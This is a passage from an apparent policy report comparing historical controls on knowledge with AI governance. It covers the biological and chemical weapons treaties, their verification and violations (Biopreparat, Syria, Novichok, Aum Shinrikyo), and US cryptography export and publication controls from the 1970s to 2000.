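Neither treaty defines development. On an ordinary reading, it starts when somebody designs or tests a particular weapon. Studying how anthrax spores behave in the lungs is then lawful and designing an anthrax bomb is not, but many cases between the two are uncertain. A researcher could also break the BWC by holding a germ that has no peaceful justification, whatever she calls her work. But either treaty would be very hard to apply to a scientist who only calculates or writes.

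### Why the drafters left research out

Britain's July 1969 draft of the Biological Weapons Convention would have banned research aimed at producing biological weapons. The identical drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union submitted in August 1971 dropped the clause, and it was never restored.

One obstacle to banning research on biological weapons was defence, because anyone who wants a vaccine or a detector has to study the germ, and perhaps also how an attacker would spread it. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969 but kept defensive research, and his written order allowed scientists to study offensive methods when planning a defence required it. The other obstacle was verification. British officials had already conceded that they knew no technical way to verify even a ban on production, and a research ban would have required inspectors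 to judge what scientists meant to do with their results.

Both treaties rely instead on a test of purpose, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion. The BWC covers germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Doctors inject botulinum toxin, for example, in doses of billionths of a gram, so a laboratory with a few milligrams may well have a lawful reason to hold it, but a government with several kilograms could not. The CWC similarly counts any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and amount fit that purpose.

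This test has the great advantage of covering substances nobody has invented yet, but governments judge their own purposes generously. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the Pentagon had built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from commercial parts, to see whether terrorists could do the same, and that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. The factory made only harmless relatives of anthrax, and American officials called both projects defensive, though they would probably have judged the same projects more harshly in Russia. Some arms control lawyers thought the bomb broke the treaty even if its purpose was defensive, because the treaty's ban on delivery devices has no exception for defence.

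### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union was one of the BWC's three depositary governments, and it violated the treaty on an enormous scale. In 1973, the year after signing, it set up Biopreparat, nominally a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Wasil and colleagues say Biopreparat employed over 50,000 people and ran for eighteen years, until 1991. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, estimated its staff at about 30,000 and that of the whole Soviet programme, which included the defence ministry's own laboratories, at 60,000. The programme produced huge quantities of anthrax and smallpox and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile. Biopreparat also made real medicines, which gave it a legitimate reason to own fermenters and freeze-dryers.

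The clearest outward sign came in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. At least 66 people died, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government publicly questioned that account in 1980 but could not send anyone to investigate.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had encouraged Nixon to give up germ weapons, at first found the tainted-meat explanation plausible. In 1992 he was finally able to take a team to the city. They worked out where the victims had been during the day at the time of the outbreak, and found that nearly all had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Sheep and cattle had died in villages further along the same line. Tainted meat would not have produced a pattern of deaths that matched the wind direction. The team established this without secret intelligence, but it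 needed access to the city and to the victims' families, which the treaty gave no one a right to demand.

Western governments learned the programme's real size from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989, and Alibek went to the United States in 1992. Wasil and colleagues argue that the programme went undetected for so long because the treaty lacked verification. That is mostly right, but the Americans had suspected a violation since at least 1980. The treaty's only remedy was a complaint to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

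Boris Yeltsin admitted early in 1992 that Russia had inherited an offensive programme, and in April he banned further work on it. In May he told a Russian newspaper that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. He was well placed to know because he had been the region's Communist Party chief at the time.

### The failed visits to Russia

After Pasechnik's defection, American and British experts visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. They saw aerosol test chambers and more production capacity than any civilian use seemed to require. Their hosts denied everything and kept them out of some rooms.

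In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to a more regular series of visits. Western teams visited several nominally civilian sites in Russia, and Russian teams visited Western ones, including Pfizer drug plants. Pfizer had never been part of a weapons programme, but one of its plants had been an American germ factory in the Second World War, and the Russians treated this as suspicious. The governments could not agree on rules for visiting military laboratories, and the visits stopped in 1994. Western inspectors have never seen inside Russia's main military germ laboratories, which belong to the same defence ministry that kept its biologists out of the ISTC.

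These visits suggest that inspectors can notice signs of a germ weapons programme but will struggle to prove that one exists if the host country resists. A fermenter looks the same whether it grows a vaccine strain or a weapon, and a crew can sterilise it in a few hours.

### The rejected protocol

Governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which had none. In 1992 and 1993, an expert group looked at 21 possible methods of checking compliance and thought that combining several of them could be useful. From 1995, diplomats negotiated a protocol to the treaty. Under it, governments would have declared their most relevant laboratories and plants, an international organisation would have visited these sites occasionally, and any party could have requested an investigation of a suspected violation.

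The United States rejected the text in July 2001. Wasil and colleagues report two objections. The American ambassador, Donald Mahley, argued that the inspections would be too weak because a cheat could still hide "significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". American officials also feared that inspectors would learn companies' commercial secrets. An inspection could fail in both ways, exposing a vaccine plant's valuable production method to a foreign competitor while weapons work goes on in an undeclared building.

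The protocol's supporters thought it would make cheating harder and give other countries a lawful way to act on their suspicions, though they did not claim it would catch every cheat. Many of them wanted to carry on without the United States but could not, because the talks ran by consensus, as CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) explains. CBW Events is the publishing name of Richard Guthrie, who has reported on BWC meetings for non-governmental groups since 2006.

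The BWC still relies on self-reporting. Each April governments are supposed to submit information about their high-security laboratories, defence research, vaccine plants, unusual outbreaks and relevant publications. This is the closest either treaty comes to monitoring research, but many governments send nothing, and nobody checks the forms.

The Biological Weapons Convention's procedure for complaints is just as weak. The first formal complaint to the Security Council came only in 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. Only China voted with Russia to set up an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Most governments considered the accusation baseless, but the Council had no inspectors to send to settle it.

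### The talks in Geneva

In 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the treaty and put verification back on the agenda for the first time since 2001. The group's mandate, reproduced in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), allows it to propose "possible legally-binding measures" and requires that any measure support scientific research and avoid harming it. The only measures the draft recommends for scientists are voluntary codes of conduct and teaching about ethics and misuse.

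Even the draft's mention of a model code, the Tianjin guidelines, has caused disagreement. In August 2026 the United States proposed deleting the reference, while China, which had earlier wanted the group to "endorse" the code, refused to accept any wording weaker than "acknowledge" (CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026)).

The group failed to finish its report in December 2025 and met twice more in 2026. By the end of August the parties had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), but agreement on a paragraph binds nobody until everyone accepts the whole report. CBW Events identifies Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) adds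 that governments remained far apart on export controls, with some wanting easier access to biological technology and others wanting to keep the right to refuse a sale.

The American position has moved since 2001, though how far is unclear. In a working paper published by the UN, the United States supported the group and was open to negotiating a supplementary agreement. But in August 2026 its delegates questioned the words "legally-binding" in the section on verification.

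Even if agreed, that section would lead to more talks about verification, not to inspections. Under the compromise text that a Dutch diplomat introduced in August, another group would discuss how to verify prohibited activities, germs and their quantities, and equipment for delivering them, according to a UN transcript. The last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and its report would go to a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic about a deal but warned that without one "the whole process risks imploding".

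### How chemical inspections work

Within 30 days of joining the CWC, governments must declare their chemical weapons and the plants that made them. They must then destroy both while inspectors watch. To stop anyone from making new weapons, the OPCW also inspects civilian industry. It sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them.

| Category | Examples | Level at which a site must normally be declared | Notice before a routine inspection |
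|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons agents and close precursors, with little or no civilian use | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | 100 g a year for research or medicine | 24 hours |
| Schedule 2: chemicals useful for weapons, with some commercial use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and dyes | 1 tonne a year for most | 48 hours |
| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tonnes a year | 120 hours |
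| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many ordinary products | 200 tonnes a year for most | 120 hours |

The treaty lets a country hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and use them only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons. A laboratory that makes under 100 g a year for research or medicine does not have to declare itself to the OPCW. Since about 10 mg of VX on the skin can kill an adult, 100 g is in principle 10,000 fatal doses. The drafters accepted that risk so that inspectors would not have to visit every university chemistry department. Most academic chemists never notice the treaty, while biologists who handle dangerous germs face much heavier rules under national licensing laws.

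At a factory, inspectors compare the equipment and records with what the company has declared, and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. Before the pandemic, they carried out about 240 industry inspections a year, and roughly 5,000 sites were open to inspection. That averages about one visit per site every twenty years, though the OPCW inspects riskier sites much more often. Routine inspections are not known to have uncovered a secret weapons programme, though they may have discouraged an unknown number.

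Companies worried about trade secrets from the start, so negotiators involved them in the design, and chemical firms hosted trial inspections before the treaty was finished. A company may cover equipment unrelated to the inspection, and inspectors must follow confidentiality rules. Inspectors can also run their chemical analyser in a restricted mode, which compares a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and does not display the rest of its contents. This lets the plant's owner show that no nerve agent is present without revealing the recipe for its product. The American chemical industry eventually lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty, whereas the drug industry helped to defeat the BWC protocol.

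### Challenge inspections

Routine visits cover only declared sites. For everywhere else the CWC has challenge inspections, which the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* describes as available "any time, anywhere", with no right of refusal. A government that suspects another sends its request to the OPCW's Director-General, and the inspectors may arrive on as little as twelve hours' notice. The Executive Council, made up of 41 member states, can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members (31) vote to do so within twelve hours. In MIRI's draft, by contrast, the Council would have to approve each challenge inspection by consensus.

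The host can still keep the team outside the site for up to 108 hours after it arrives in the country, and can then negotiate over which rooms and papers the inspectors see. The American law that put the treaty into effect goes further by letting the president refuse a challenge inspection that might threaten national security. When the Senate approved the treaty, it also barred inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. Other countries could reasonably claim the same exemptions.

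No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection, even though the United States has repeatedly accused other members of violations. Accusers have reason to hold back, because they may have to reveal how they got their information, they will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing, and the accused may demand an inspection in return. The longer governments go without using the procedure, the more hostile the first request will look.

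### Destroying the stockpiles

The CWC's great success is disarmament. Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors verified the destruction of all of it. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, both well past the final deadline of 2012. Together they had held about 94 per cent of the total.

The United States and the Soviet Union had decided to get rid of most of their chemical weapons before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed. Congress ordered the destruction of much of the American stockpile in 1985, and in 1990 the two countries agreed to stop production and make deep cuts. Inspections let each side believe that the other was carrying out the cuts.

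### Syria

Syria was a much harder case. In August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, or over 1,400 by the American government's count. The United States threatened air strikes, and that threat led Syria to admit inspectors under a deal brokered by Russia. Syria joined the CWC and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which ships had carried out of the country by June 2014. The OPCW, whose inspectors made the disarmament possible, won the Nobel Peace Prize while the work was under way.

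Syria kept part of its programme. Its forces dropped chlorine on rebel areas and used sarin again in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Chlorine is not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules because it is needed to clean drinking water, but using it to kill people is still banned because the convention's prohibition depends on a chemical's purpose.

The Security Council set up a team to establish who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. When the team blamed the Syrian government, Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate. OPCW members responded in June 2018 by voting to let the organisation name attackers itself, and in 2020 its investigators held the Syrian air force responsible for three attacks in 2017. In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done so to any member. Wasil and colleagues conclude that the matter remained largely unresolved,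 with Russia protecting Syria at the Security Council. American air strikes in 2017 and 2018 did not end the dispute either.

Syria opened up to inspectors only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. About a year later, a UN official told the Security Council that more than 100 sites, besides the 26 Syria had declared, might have been involved in its chemical weapons program, according to the UN's *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. By then OPCW teams had visited 23 places with the new government's help, and thought that at least two should have been declared. Some of the 100 or more sites will turn out to have had no role, but Assad's officials still seem to have hidden much from the inspectors who questioned them for a decade, as Iraq had from nuclear inspectors before 1991.

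### Novichok and the problem of new agents

Soviet chemists developed a family of nerve agents called Novichoks in the last two decades of the Cold War. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked at the institute responsible, exposed the programme in the Russian press in 1991 and 1992. The authorities jailed and prosecuted him, then dropped the case. He later moved to the United States, and in 2008 he published a book that included the agents' chemical structures.

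Novichoks were already illegal as weapons under the test of purpose, but they were not on the schedules, so no one had to declare them. Western governments knew about them and kept quiet, and in 2009 the State Department told its diplomats to avoid discussing Mirzayanov's book. The schedules are public, so adding a new agent to them would have confirmed that it worked, much as the lawsuit against *The Progressive* had helped confirm Morland's article.

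In March 2018, six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a Novichok in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died in July after handling a discarded bottle of the poison. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it. OPCW laboratories confirmed the identity of the chemical. Britain and its allies expelled about 150 Russian diplomats but did not ask for a challenge inspection. Inspectors would have been looking for a few grams of liquid somewhere in Russia, and a delay of several days would have left plenty of time to move it.

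The members added Novichoks to Schedule 1 in November 2019, the first change to the schedules since the treaty took effect. Russia joined the consensus after the members also accepted a group of chemicals it had proposed. The new entries became binding in June 2020. That August, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and OPCW laboratories identified a similar nerve agent that was not on the expanded list.

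Lists tell customs officers and factory managers exactly what to look for, but a chemist can avoid them by changing part of a molecule. The CWC handles this better than a list alone would because it also judges chemicals by their purpose, and that test still applied to the poison in Navalny's blood. Enforcement was weaker. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council in a 2023 election but remains a voting member of the organization. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States has since accused Russian troops of using chemical weapons in Ukraine.

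### Aum Shinrikyo

The treaties bind governments, not private groups like Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect with thousands of followers, a lot of money and a number of science graduates. The sect tried biological weapons first. Between 1990 and 1993, its members attempted to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo, but apparently made nobody seriously ill. Their anthrax was a harmless strain used in animal vaccines.

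Aum Shinrikyo had more success with chemical weapons than with biological ones. In June 1994 the sect released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, and seven people soon died. On 20 March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin, killing thirteen people and sending thousands to hospital. The sect had built a plant to make sarin by the tonne, but the plant never worked properly. Many more people would have died in Tokyo if the sarin had not been impure and crudely spread.

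When the Aum Shinrikyo sect attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) was not yet in force, and Japanese law did not clearly forbid a private group to make sarin. Parliament passed such a law within weeks of the attack, and Japan joined the treaty later that year. Even if the treaty had applied, international inspectors would probably not have caught the sect, because it bought its ingredients through front companies, would not have declared its plant, and was not suspected by any foreign government. Article VII of the CWC is more relevant because it obliges each country to make chemical weapons a crime for people on its territory, so that its own police can act.

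The police had warning late in 1994, when they found sarin residues in soil near the sect's compound. A newspaper reported the discovery on New Year's Day. The police moved slowly, partly because they were reluctant to raid a religious organisation. Aum's leaders learned that a raid was coming and attacked the underground two days before it.

The sect's biologists could read the published literature, but they lacked the practical skill to obtain a lethal strain, keep it alive and spread it. The need for that skill was a barrier even to a well-funded group in the 1990s, but the sect's failures are a poor guide to what a similar group could do with today's laboratory services and software.

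### How much did inspection matter?

The CWC's inspectors are one of at least three possible explanations for why it worked and the BWC, which had none, failed. Wasil and colleagues come close to attributing the difference to inspections when they contrast the OPCW's powers with the lack of verification that let Soviet cheating continue under the BWC.

One factor in how well these treaties have held is the weapons' military usefulness. Nixon gave up germ weapons before there was a treaty, since his advisers thought them slow and unpredictable and he had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Most other governments never wanted them. Guthrie notes in CBW Events that biological weapons did not spread as many people had feared, and gives the Biological Weapons Convention a major part of the credit. The treaty strengthened the taboo, but its influence is hard to separate from that of the weapons'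 poor reputation among generals. Chemical weapons had also lost much of their value against armies with gas masks and protective suits. They remained useful against people without that protection, and governments used them against Iranian soldiers and Kurdish villagers in the 1980s and Syrian civilians later.

Violations are also easier to hide with biological weapons than with chemical ones. A chemical attack on a battlefield takes tonnes of agent, which require plants, tanks and deliveries. But a single bacterium that weighs a trillionth of a gram and divides every half hour will, given enough food, multiply into about a gram in twenty hours. The accounting that nuclear inspectors use cannot work for germs, because a government can destroy its whole stock before an inspection and regrow it from one vial.

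Inspections can still uncover a biological weapons program. After the 1991 war, UN inspectors investigated Iraq's imports of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria. Iraq had bought tens of tonnes, many times what its hospitals could use, and could not explain where much of it had gone. In July 1995 it admitted producing germs for weapons, and in August, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, it admitted a good deal more. But no BWC protocol would have given inspectors anything like the powers they had in defeated Iraq.

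Governments' decisions to disarm seem to have depended mostly on how useful they found the weapons. How sure outsiders can be that a government disarmed seems to depend mostly on inspection. They know to the tonne how much declared nerve agent Russia destroyed, but almost nothing about what remains in its military biological laboratories. Inspections in 1975 might have made Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, smaller or at least exposed it sooner. But the Soviet Union refused intrusive inspections on its territory until the second half of the 1980s and would not have signed a treaty that required them.

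## Controls on cryptography in the United States

From the 1970s until 2000, the American government tried several ways to slow the spread of work by cryptographers, who design and break codes. This work consisted of mathematics and computer programs, so officials had no physical material to count, as they would with uranium or nerve agent. The chemical and biological weapons treaties have little effect on scientists who only calculate or write, as cryptographers mostly do. Among past attempts to police knowledge, the controls on cryptography most closely resemble restrictions on research into AI algorithms.

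### What public-key cryptography changed

Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages used to need a shared secret key. An army could send one by courier, but this was impractical for a shop with many customers. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University described a way round this, public-key cryptography. Each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to her, and keeps a second key secret, which decrypts it. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) soon found a practical method, known as RSA. In a toy version, the recipient publishes the numbers 33 and 3. To send her the number 4, you cube it to get 64, divide by 33 and send the remainder, 31. She raises 31 to the power of 7, her secret number, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 × 11 can work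 out the 7. When the number used in place of 33 is hundreds of digits long, nobody knows how to split it in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports the agency's fear that published research might lead foreign governments to adopt codes it could not break, or to realise that their existing codes were weak. Research might also expose weaknesses in American codes, which could shorten the working life of equipment meant to last for decades. Some American coding machines then still in use dated from soon after the Second World War, and the agency was designing new ones to last until 2030.

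The NSA regarded Diffie and Hellman's technique as classified, though it accepted that they had found it without access to secrets. British government mathematicians had worked out much the same methods by 1974 and kept them secret, but the American academics found them independently within about four years.

### The 1977 letter

American law treated cryptographic equipment as a munition, and the arms-export regulations required a licence to send it, or technical data about it, abroad. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, warning that papers at its upcoming symposium might break those rules. He gave only his home address. A Senate committee later found that he had written on his own initiative. He had also been promoting the same idea inside the agency, which was looking for ways to keep cryptography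 from becoming public.

Stanford's lawyer told Hellman he thought applying the rules to research was unconstitutional, but that only a court could settle it. He said the university would defend Hellman and appeal, but "if all appeals are exhausted, we can't go to jail for you" (*The Professor vs. the NSA* gives Hellman's account). He also advised against letting students give their own talks, so Hellman presented their papers in October. At MIT, the inventors of RSA stopped mailing copies of their paper for several months while lawyers considered the risk.

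The letter changed what researchers did for a few months, although no official decision was behind it and the government took no action against anyone. In May 1978, Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that using the export rules to license the publication of cryptography research would violate the First Amendment.

### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gave the government a firmer legal basis for keeping inventions secret. The Patent Office shows defence agencies any application that might affect national security, and if an agency objects to publication, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely. It can cover work the inventor did alone with private money. Inventors can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation, but cannot get the patent while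 the order stands. More than 5,000 orders have been in force in recent years.

In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by Professor George Davida. Six months later, Davida received a secrecy order. He could face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the principles of his invention to anyone except federal agents, including his students. Wallerstein notes that the Patent Office gave him no reason or end date for the order and did not tell him how to appeal.

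That spring, the government issued a similar order to three engineers in Seattle who had invented a cheap voice scrambler. Several companies were interested in the device, but the order stopped the engineers from marketing it, according to Reason's *Data Privacy*. Both cases caused a public outcry. The government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' in October.

The Act does little to restrict academics because it mainly affects people who apply for patents, and it works badly once an idea is public. In 1987 the Patent Office, at the US Army's request, issued a secrecy order on a method of proving identity that three Israeli researchers had already described at conferences. The office soon withdrew that order too.

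### Voluntary review of papers

The NSA also wanted a law limiting publication, and when it failed to get one it turned to cooperation, as Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) recounts in *Keeping Secrets*. One approach was to influence research grants. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of academic research, had agreed in 1977 to let the NSA comment on cryptography proposals, but would not accept objections without reasons. In 1980 the NSA warned that publishing the likely results of proposals by Adleman and Rivest would harm national security, and suggested they seek NSA funding instead. The NSF still funded Adleman, on condition that he hand over any results that might need to be secret and wait up to sixty days for a decision. MIT objected to the same wording in Rivest's grant and negotiated different terms.

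The other approach was prepublication review. In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a nine-member group that included the NSA's chief lawyer. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge the need for secrecy. It recommended a system in which both participation and compliance would be voluntary. Authors would send papers to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency would return them promptly with any changes it wanted and, as far as possible, its reasons. An author who disagreed could ask for a ruling from five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.

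Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that basic research is hard to separate from knowledge that applies to real systems, and that a voluntary scheme could become compulsory.

By 1982, authors had submitted about 46 papers. The NSA judged two of them sensitive, and Wallerstein reports that both cases ended to everyone's satisfaction. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), which Congress had requested, found that the scheme was still running. The NSA had asked for only a few changes over the years, the compulsion Davida feared had not come about, and there seemed to have been no long-term chilling effect on academic research.

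The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip past a voluntary system, and in 1989 a paper became public even though the author's employer had cooperated with the agency. Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose work Hellman had presented in 1977, had designed new encryption methods for Xerox. Xerox agreed to the NSA's request not to publish them, but a reviewer passed the paper to a programmer, John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

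Wallerstein doubted that other fields could easily copy the scheme. Cryptography then had a few dozen researchers who together published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the agency that reviewed their papers understood the subject because it used cryptography itself.

### Export licences and weak keys

Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, argue that the government soon accepted that it could not control research and controlled product exports instead. Both were prominent critics of the policy, and Diffie had co-invented public-key cryptography, which the government had tried to contain, but their account of how the policy worked is convincing. The typical American computer company made over half its sales abroad. Building one version with strong encryption for Americans and another with weak encryption for foreigners was expensive, and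 it made clear to foreign customers that their version was inferior. Many companies therefore sold the weak version to everybody, although no law restricted cryptography inside the United States.

A deal in 1992 made export approval much quicker for products with keys of up to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, and there are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys. In January 1996 an MIT undergraduate used a single $83,000 graphics computer to find a 40-bit key in eight days. Trying every 40-bit key on that machine would have taken 15 days, and trying every 56-bit key, the length used in the government's own Data Encryption Standard, would have taken about 2,750 years. The National Research Council could find no specific analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and thought it was probably a political compromise.

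The NSA denied that the export rules did any harm at home. In written answers that Abernathy, a Houston reporter, published as *The NSA Papers* (1992), it said it approved over 90 per cent of the licence applications referred to it and knew of no American firm that the rules had kept from making or using encryption equipment in the country. The figure leaves out companies that never applied. One firm told the National Research Council that it had removed all cryptography from a product because it expected trouble over exports. Most sites that distributed Kerberos, a free program that checks users' identities, had removed its cryptographic code, even though the government meant to exempt identity checks.

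### Phil Zimmermann

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypted email with keys much longer than the export rules allowed. Other people put it on the internet, and copies soon went abroad. Customs agents began investigating Zimmermann in 1993 for exporting munitions without a licence, and a federal grand jury in San Jose heard evidence.

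Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without explaining why. Diffie and Landau suggest that a book contributed to the decision. MIT Press had printed PGP's entire source code in a typeface that scanners could easily read, and the government did not try to stop it. Prosecutors would also have struggled to prove that Zimmermann himself had sent the program overseas. The investigation kept him under threat of prison for three years, but it did not get the program back, and it made PGP famous. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and rebuilt the program without breaking American rules.

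### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced an encrypted phone for the mass market, and officials feared that criminals would use such phones to defeat wiretaps. The White House responded in April 1993 with the Clipper chip. The chip used a strong encryption algorithm with an 80-bit key, designed by the NSA, but the government would keep a copy of every chip's key, split between two agencies. Each call carried an encrypted field that identified the chip and contained the key for that call. Police with legal authority could collect both halves of the chip's key, use them to recover the call's key, and listen.

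Nearly everyone who sent the government written comments opposed the Clipper plan. The encryption method was secret, so outside researchers could not check it, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone that American officials could tap. The government adopted Clipper anyway in February 1994 as a voluntary standard. That year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could forge the coded field that police needed to unlock a call. Only a 16-bit checksum protected the field, so trying random values produced a valid forgery after about 40 minutes on average. AT&T sold phones with the chip, but few buyers outside the government wanted them.

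### Is source code protected speech?

Meanwhile, programmers challenged the export rules in court. People often wrongly say that two of the cases established that code is speech or struck down the rules.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. The State Department told him he would need an arms-export licence. He sued in 1995, and a trial judge ruled in his favour. On 6 May 1999 a panel of the federal appeal court for the western states agreed by two votes to one. It held that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint (a requirement to get official permission before speaking). The panel objected in particular that officials had almost unlimited discretion and that applicants could not appeal to a court.

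That September the appeals court agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion, so the opinion is not a precedent. The rehearing never took place. The government changed its rules in January 2000, and the case went back to the trial court. Bernstein also challenged the new rules, but the judge dismissed the challenge in 2003 after the government indicated it would not enforce them against what he was doing.

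Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that he needed an export licence for most of the programs, but not for a printed book chapter containing some of the same code. The trial court sided with the government, reasoning that code is mainly functional rather than expressive. On 4 April 2000 the appeal court reversed, holding that the First Amendment protects source code. It did not strike down the export rules, but sent the case back for the lower court to consider the new version of them. It added that national security interests might justify regulating code for what it does.

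The *Junger* ruling binds federal courts only in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. In 2001 an appeal court in New York agreed that code is speech but still upheld an order forbidding a website to post a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did. The Supreme Court has not settled the question. A US law requiring licences to publish code for training AI models would face a serious legal challenge, and the outcome is hard to predict. A ban on papers that explain a method in English would probably be even harder to defend.

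### Why the government gave way

Commercial pressure did more than the courts to end the controls. By the mid-1990s companies wanted to take payments over the internet, and customers abroad would not trust encryption that a student could break. Rival suppliers were ready to supply them, and one survey had counted 1,181 cryptography products worldwide by March 1996. That year the National Research Council recommended free export of 56-bit products.

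Late in 1996 the Clinton administration moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods, those with both civilian and military uses. It also allowed exports of encryption with 56-bit keys for two years, but only by companies that promised to develop products whose keys the government could recover. In July 1998 a civil liberties group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, showed that a machine costing under $250,000 could find a 56-bit key in 56 hours. In September the government dropped the key-recovery condition and let companies export 56-bit products freely, but by then customers wanted 128-bit keys.

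Support was also growing in Congress for a bill to free encryption exports, which was ready for a House vote by 1999. Vice President Al Gore, who was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support, announced in September that the administration would change the rules itself. From 14 January 2000, companies could export retail products with keys of any length after a single government review. Programmers could post free source code if they notified the government. The European Union loosened its controls in June, and the administration relaxed its rules further in July to keep American companies competitive. Some restrictions remained, especially on sales to foreign governments.

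Diffie and Landau add two less obvious causes. Loose groups of volunteers in many countries were writing more of the world's software, so no single company could be held responsible for it. The American military also wanted to save money by buying commercial products, which would be secure enough only if manufacturers could sell the same strong encryption everywhere.

### Who had to wait, and what it cost

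The controls hardly affected the targets that mattered most to the NSA. Major powers built their own codes, banks had an exemption, and anyone determined enough could download PGP from 1991. The controls mostly delayed ordinary customers of American software, at home and abroad, who probably got strong encryption in everyday products five to ten years later than they otherwise would have. Even that may overstate the effect of the rules, because cost and indifference clearly delayed adoption too. Browsers did not load most web pages over encrypted connections until about 2017, long after the government had relaxed the rules.

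Some of the weak encryption outlived the rules. In 2015 researchers found that more than a quarter of encrypted websites still accepted the old export-grade keys. An attacker who could interfere with a connection could make both sides use one, then break it with about $100 of rented computing. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) also links export-grade cryptography to flaws found in 2023 in TETRA, a radio system used by police and emergency services. One of TETRA's encryption methods had an 80-bit key that was effectively only 32 bits long, short enough for an ordinary computer to break in about a minute. TETRA is a European standard, so American rules were not solely responsible for its flaws.

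Vermeer also finds some evidence that American software companies lost sales to foreign rivals, and argues that the dispute created lasting distrust of the NSA. That distrust made later cooperation harder, even though the voluntary review began with a fair amount of goodwill.

Paper review seems to have hindered researchers only a little, but the export rules hindered people who wrote software considerably more. Junger said that he could not safely admit foreign students to his course. Some work moved abroad. The developers of OpenBSD, a free operating system, based it in Canada and had people outside the United States write its cryptography. OpenSSL, which later protected much of the web, grew out of a program written in Australia. Nobody can count the papers that cryptographers never wrote, but the field grew quickly throughout the period, which supports the National Research Council's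 view that academic research did not suffer much in the long run.

### The case for delay

The National Research Council found that intelligence officials wanted to delay the spread of strong cryptography, even though they knew they would eventually be able to read fewer messages. On this view, each year in which most foreign messages were sent unencrypted was valuable.

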